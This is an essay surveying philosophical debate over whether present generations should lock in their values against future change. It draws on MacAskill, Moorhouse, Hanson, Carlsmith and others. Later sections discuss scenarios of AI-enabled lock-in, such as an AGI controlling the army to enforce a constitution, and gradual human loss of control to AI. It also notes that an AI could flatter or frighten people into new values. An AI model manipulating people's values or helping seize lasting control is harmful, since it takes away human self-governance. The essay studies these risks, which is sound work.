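In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel questions whether people have ever had the control they fear losing to AI. He observes that nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, widespread slavery and stricter social hierarchies would follow. He thinks no generation gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or substantial random drift.

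He separates whether the outcome will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. He believes that the AI revolution could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by those of hunter-gatherers, partly because human biology biases people towards certain values and AI systems need not share those biases. But people might have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did. His example is the film *The Matrix*, whose characters live in a simulation run by machines. They may have about as much influence on the long-run future as people did twenty thousand years ago, but far less control over their own lives.

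Garfinkel adds that losing a chance to choose the future is bad only if people would have chosen a better future than the default one. He also thinks that changes in values have mostly followed changes in technology and the economy. He guesses that without those technological and economic changes, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. If he is right, people who want to preserve particular values may achieve more by influencing how societies use AI than by teaching those values.

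### The grid for two generations

Grace treats "our values" as a fixed standard, meaning particular things that people care about now, such as enjoyment or honesty, and not whatever people care about at the time. On this view, if later people stop valuing those things, the future is worse, even if the change was gradual and nobody minded. Later people can treat their own values as a fixed standard in the same way.

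As a hypothetical example, suppose people today give a rating of 10 to a future in which their values last and 2 to one in which their values change. Later people will rate their own future at 10 if the values last and 12 if the values change.

| | Future in which values last | Future in which values change |
|---|---|---|
| Present people | 10 | 2 |
| Later people, if values last | 10 | Not stated |
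| Later people, if values change | Not stated | 12 |

The rules for one person's changing preferences then give these results, where *w* is the weight of present people:

| Rule | Values last | Values change | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences only | 10 | 2 | Lasting |
| Diagonal rule | 10 | 12 | Change |
| Weighting rule | 10 | 12 − 10*w* | Change if *w* is below 0.2 |
| Present preferences conditional on lasting, and left out | 10 | 12 | Change |
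| Present preferences conditional on lasting, fulfilled ones counted and lapsed ones scored at zero | 20 | 12 | Lasting |

The change is a loss by both the fixed standard and the rule that counts only present preferences, but for different reasons. If a drug in the water made everyone alive today welcome the change, present preferences would favour it, but it would still be a loss by the fixed standard.

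Each rule assumes something about whose ratings we can compare. Counting only present preferences assumes the least, because the same people rate both futures and only the order of their ratings matters. But the figures don't show disagreement among those people. The 10 is an average, and some of them may be people who would welcome the change.

The diagonal rule compares one group's 10 with the changed group's 12, though at most one of the groups will ever exist. If a unit on the changed group's scale is worth only three-quarters of a unit on the other's, the 12 becomes 9 and the verdict reverses. In August, Maria could at least remember how much she had wanted in March to go to the festival, but nobody will be able to remember belonging to both groups.

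The weighting rule also needs a weight for the present. If each generation gets equal weight and there are *n* later generations, the present generation's weight is 1/(*n* + 1), so the rule favors change when *n* is greater than four. Over a long future, the present hardly counts, and the rule agrees with the diagonal rule. Pettigrew might give the present more weight because it is closer to the person deciding, but he designed his rule for the selves of one person, not for generations of strangers.

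All the totals also assume that both futures contain the same number of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse use total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, to show how much this can matter. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian could therefore regard the shift to smaller families, which most people now take for granted, as an enormous loss.

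The rating of 12 might itself be engineered, as it would be after Arneson's pill. MacAskill thinks a dictator with advanced AI would not need to oppress a resentful population, because the regime could design its citizens to endorse it (*Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought, 2025). If present people have half the weight, engineers can make the rule favor the change by designing people who would rate their future above 18. If present people have nine-tenths of the weight, the rating must be above 82, but engineers who can choose how strongly people feel could achieve that too. Only a rule that gives later people no weight, or one that takes account of how they got their values, prevents this.

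### When present preferences are conditional

The last two rows of the table apply when present people want their values to prevail only if later people still hold them. If values change, the present preference lapses, and on McDaniel and Ben Bradley's account it is neither fulfilled nor frustrated. This does not settle how to add up the totals.

We could leave the present preference out of both futures, so that lasting values score 10 and change scores 12. Or we could count it where it is fulfilled and give it zero where it lapses. Lasting values then score 20, with 10 for the present people and 10 for the later ones, while change still scores 12. Scoring lapsed preferences at zero rewards a society for making sure that its preferences never lapse. But people whose preference is conditional don't mind whether the condition holds, at least as far as that preference goes. Leo gains nothing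 by making sure that he will still want to swim. So leaving the preference out seems better in such cases.

There are probably fewer values than one might hope that people want upheld only as long as others share them. People today may want hip hop to flourish only as long as someone likes it. But a devout woman wants her great-grandchildren to keep the faith especially if they are tempted to drop it, and few people oppose torture only as long as everyone else does.

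### The anti-realist case for lock-in

Moral realists have a reason to leave later people free to change their values, since later people may discover moral truths that we have missed. Anti-realists do not have this reason. They can argue that no discovery could show present people to be wrong in rating the changed future at 2, so present people should keep their values in power if they can. Keeping one set of values in power for a very long time is called lock-in.

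MacAskill and Moorhouse do not recommend this, but they support one of its premises. They discuss subjectivism, which in its simplest version holds that one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. A subjectivist of this kind would think later people had got things right only if they came to share the subjectivist's own present preferences. More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what people would prefer after ideal reflection, but MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to think that everyone would reach the same conclusions. Even people who start with the same views could end up far apart if they reflect in slightly different ways for long enough.

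MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so agreed that only pleasure and suffering matter, could want very different futures. To want the same future, the two would also have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has yet had, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If nothing makes one answer correct, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they gave the same one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that subjectivists should not expect society to converge on a view they would endorse.

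An anti-realist can still be wrong by their own standards. They may support a policy because of a factual mistake, or hold two conflicting principles without noticing. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes how such people can defer to reflection, giving less authority to what they now feel and more to what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. Locking in today's opinions would also preserve these mistakes.

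This is a good objection to locking in detailed opinions, but it supports deferring only to later people who have reflected in a way that we would endorse. If Hanson is right that argument rarely moves values, most changes in values will not come from such reflection. An anti-realist who accepts both points would want to let argument change future values but would see no reason to let them drift.

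The argument for lock-in also leads to conclusions its supporters would probably not want. In a later essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith follows the argument through. If small differences in values lead to very different futures, and there is no truth on which people will converge, then people have reason to distrust AIs, later generations, their neighbours, and even themselves after reading a book or falling in love. Someone who accepted this would have to conclude that "this precise person-moment needs to become dictator". Carlsmith does not hold this view, and he expects that many other people's ideal futures would seem good to him.

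Anti-realists who want to lock in "our" values have to say whose values those are, since a devout woman and her atheist neighbour each have the same reason to lock in their own. They might do better to bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people with ordinary moral views shaping the Milky Way while a smaller group of total utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups could then get nearly everything they want. Such bargains do not require a shared moral truth, but later people cannot take part in them.

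### The parity objection

Past generations could have made the same argument for locking in their values against ours. If the Athenians of Aristotle's time had done so, we might still have slavery. Many people think this refutes the case for lock-in.

One version of the objection is that we are glad the Greeks did not control our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost everyone is glad that the process that created them did not produce people with different values instead. If we carelessly brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered. Appealing to this gladness fills in one of the missing ratings in the grid, the one that changed people would give to a future in which values had lasted. That rating will nearly always be low, whatever the change, just as the willing slave in Bricker's example prefers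 his own life.

Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. If we could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and convinced him, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. This version does count against locking in unexamined values. But Hanson cannot use it, since he holds that the Greeks would be horrified by our values even on reflection. If he is right, they had a reason to stop us, and if we follow their example by not interfering, we accept a future that horrifies us.

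An anti-realist can consistently say that the Greeks would have had reason to lock in their values and that we have reason to be glad they didn't. Similarly, two candidates in an election can each have reason to want to win without having to think the other is confused.

We don't know how the Greeks would have judged us. Mowshowitz thinks that most of them would approve of most of our values, including the abolition of slavery, after an initial shock. He suggests that worshippers of Apollo had practical reasons and would lose interest once they saw that worship brought no benefits. Hanson replies that people's attitudes to marriage, war and death mostly don't rest on practical reasons like these. Even if long reflection would have changed a Greek's mind, a short conversation might not have. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a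 Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

We cannot settle the matter by pointing to moral progress either. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, it is trivially true that values have moved towards modern ones, and our own views are largely the product of that movement. They suggest that the trend towards liberal values may be a historical accident, and that modern values might now be more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Or liberal values may suit industrial economies, in which case they might not survive in an economy where human labour has no value.

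Supporters of lock-in could also say that locking in the values of Athens would have harmed no one, since the heirs would have shared those values and rated their world at 10. But the enslaved people there would not have, and an average rating of 10 can conceal them. This point about enslaved people seems to be the best part of the parity objection, since it does not depend on our values being better than the Greeks' or on what Aristotle would have come to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that much of the progress against discrimination came from its victims' own protest and persuasion. Chickens cannot protest or persuade, and people may design digital minds that never complain. A lock-in today would therefore risk making permanent whatever we are doing to beings whose preferences hardly affect ours.

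### Wanting successors to think for themselves

People today care about how their successors come to hold their values, as well as which values prevail. Many parents want their children to share their outlook but would be dismayed to learn that the children shared it because they were unable to question it. Hanson appeals to this attitude when he asks Grace why we should not let our descendants choose what they become, as we do. Anti-realists can want this as much as anyone, because they can want their successors to think freely without believing that those successors will discover any truths.

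The wish that later generations think for themselves can change the verdict even if we count only present preferences. In the grid, present people rate lasting values 8 points above change. If they would subtract more than 8 points from a future in which nobody could question inherited values, they would prefer to let values change. But the wish does not make every change welcome. Parents who hope their children will think for themselves may be glad if the children leave the church but horrified if they take up torture. Letting values change does not always satisfy the wish either, because people whom an AI system has flattered or frightened into new values have not thought for themselves.

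It is also hard to apply to minds that do not yet exist. Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* discusses the writer C. S. Lewis, who foresaw a generation with the power to decide what all later people would value. Lewis called its leaders the conditioners. He thought that parents who believe in an objective moral law pass on something that binds them too, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. He thought that conditioners who do not believe in such a law treat the young as a poultry-keeper treats chickens, and rule over them as tyrants.

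Carlsmith thinks that people who build advanced AI could end up in much the same position as Lewis's conditioners, and that they cannot escape it by declining to choose the AI's values. An AI system has no natural values that its makers could leave alone, and values that result from carelessness or the pursuit of profit may be dangerous. He complains that Lewis never seriously considers what follows if there is no moral law. If there is none, the conditioners break no law by imposing their preferences, but they may strongly prefer not to be tyrants. That preference gives them a reason to build minds that can question what their makers taught them, though perhaps not minds that are equally likely to value anything at all.

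Keeping people free to change their minds may require making some things permanent. MacAskill called this the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), saying that we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He proposed a long reflection, a stable period, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people would debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any central power strong enough to bring about a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, would risk causing the lock-in MacAskill fears. MacAskill wanted free speech and a diversity of cultures during the reflection, which would help, but someone would have to enforce these too.

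### Could anyone lock values in?

Until now, all rulers have died, and none has been able to fix what the next generation would want. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove these limits. They call a feature of society locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might ever adopt becomes much smaller.

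MacAskill illustrates their argument with a hypothetical government that dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution and gives it control over the police and the army, which by then consist of AIs and robots. It stores copies of the AGI in several places in case some are destroyed. As the working AIs learn and change, it regularly loads an original copy to check that they still have the original goal. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

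He describes other routes too. Leaders who could live indefinitely, or upload their minds to computers, would not need successors. People might alter their own brains to make a belief unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or party. And if territory were easy to defend, as might be true of distant star systems, whoever settled it first could keep it.

A ruler could achieve lock-in without having all this technology at the outset. A world government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to find a way to secure it for twenty more, and then forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks the point of no return could come well before permanent control is possible.

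Hanson was sceptical in 2022 because firms, cities and nations can last for centuries, and software forever, but their values or functions still change. An immortal ruler might change too, and would also have to defeat everyone else. The scheme MacAskill describes partly answers this, because it compares working AIs with an unchanged original instead of relying only on their immortality. But it assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. A stored copy would preserve any error in that goal. It might also interpret the constitution in a new situation in a way its founders would have hated, so the system could be very stable without preserving the values anyone intended.

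MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely lasting effects on how good the future is, though he does not claim that lock-in is certain. He guesses that uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Debate about these essays continued in April 2026, when Toby Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026) invited readers of an online forum to put questions to Moorhouse.

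The people most likely to achieve a lock-in may not share most people's values. MacAskill expects future dictators to be unusually prone to traits such as sadism and narcissism. If such a person locked in their own values, present people might rate the result below 2. So the anti-realist argument gives most people a reason to oppose any lock-in they would not control, even if they would welcome one that preserved their own values.

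Preventing lock-in would not by itself leave later people in charge. In an interview that Wilbin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that humans could gradually lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted. As AIs took over work and government, fewer institutions would need people, and more of culture would consist of machines communicating with one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise warn that competition might produce a future nobody chose, even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. Values would then change without later people having reflected on them, so those who want their successors to think freely would have as much reason to regret the change as those who want their own values to last.
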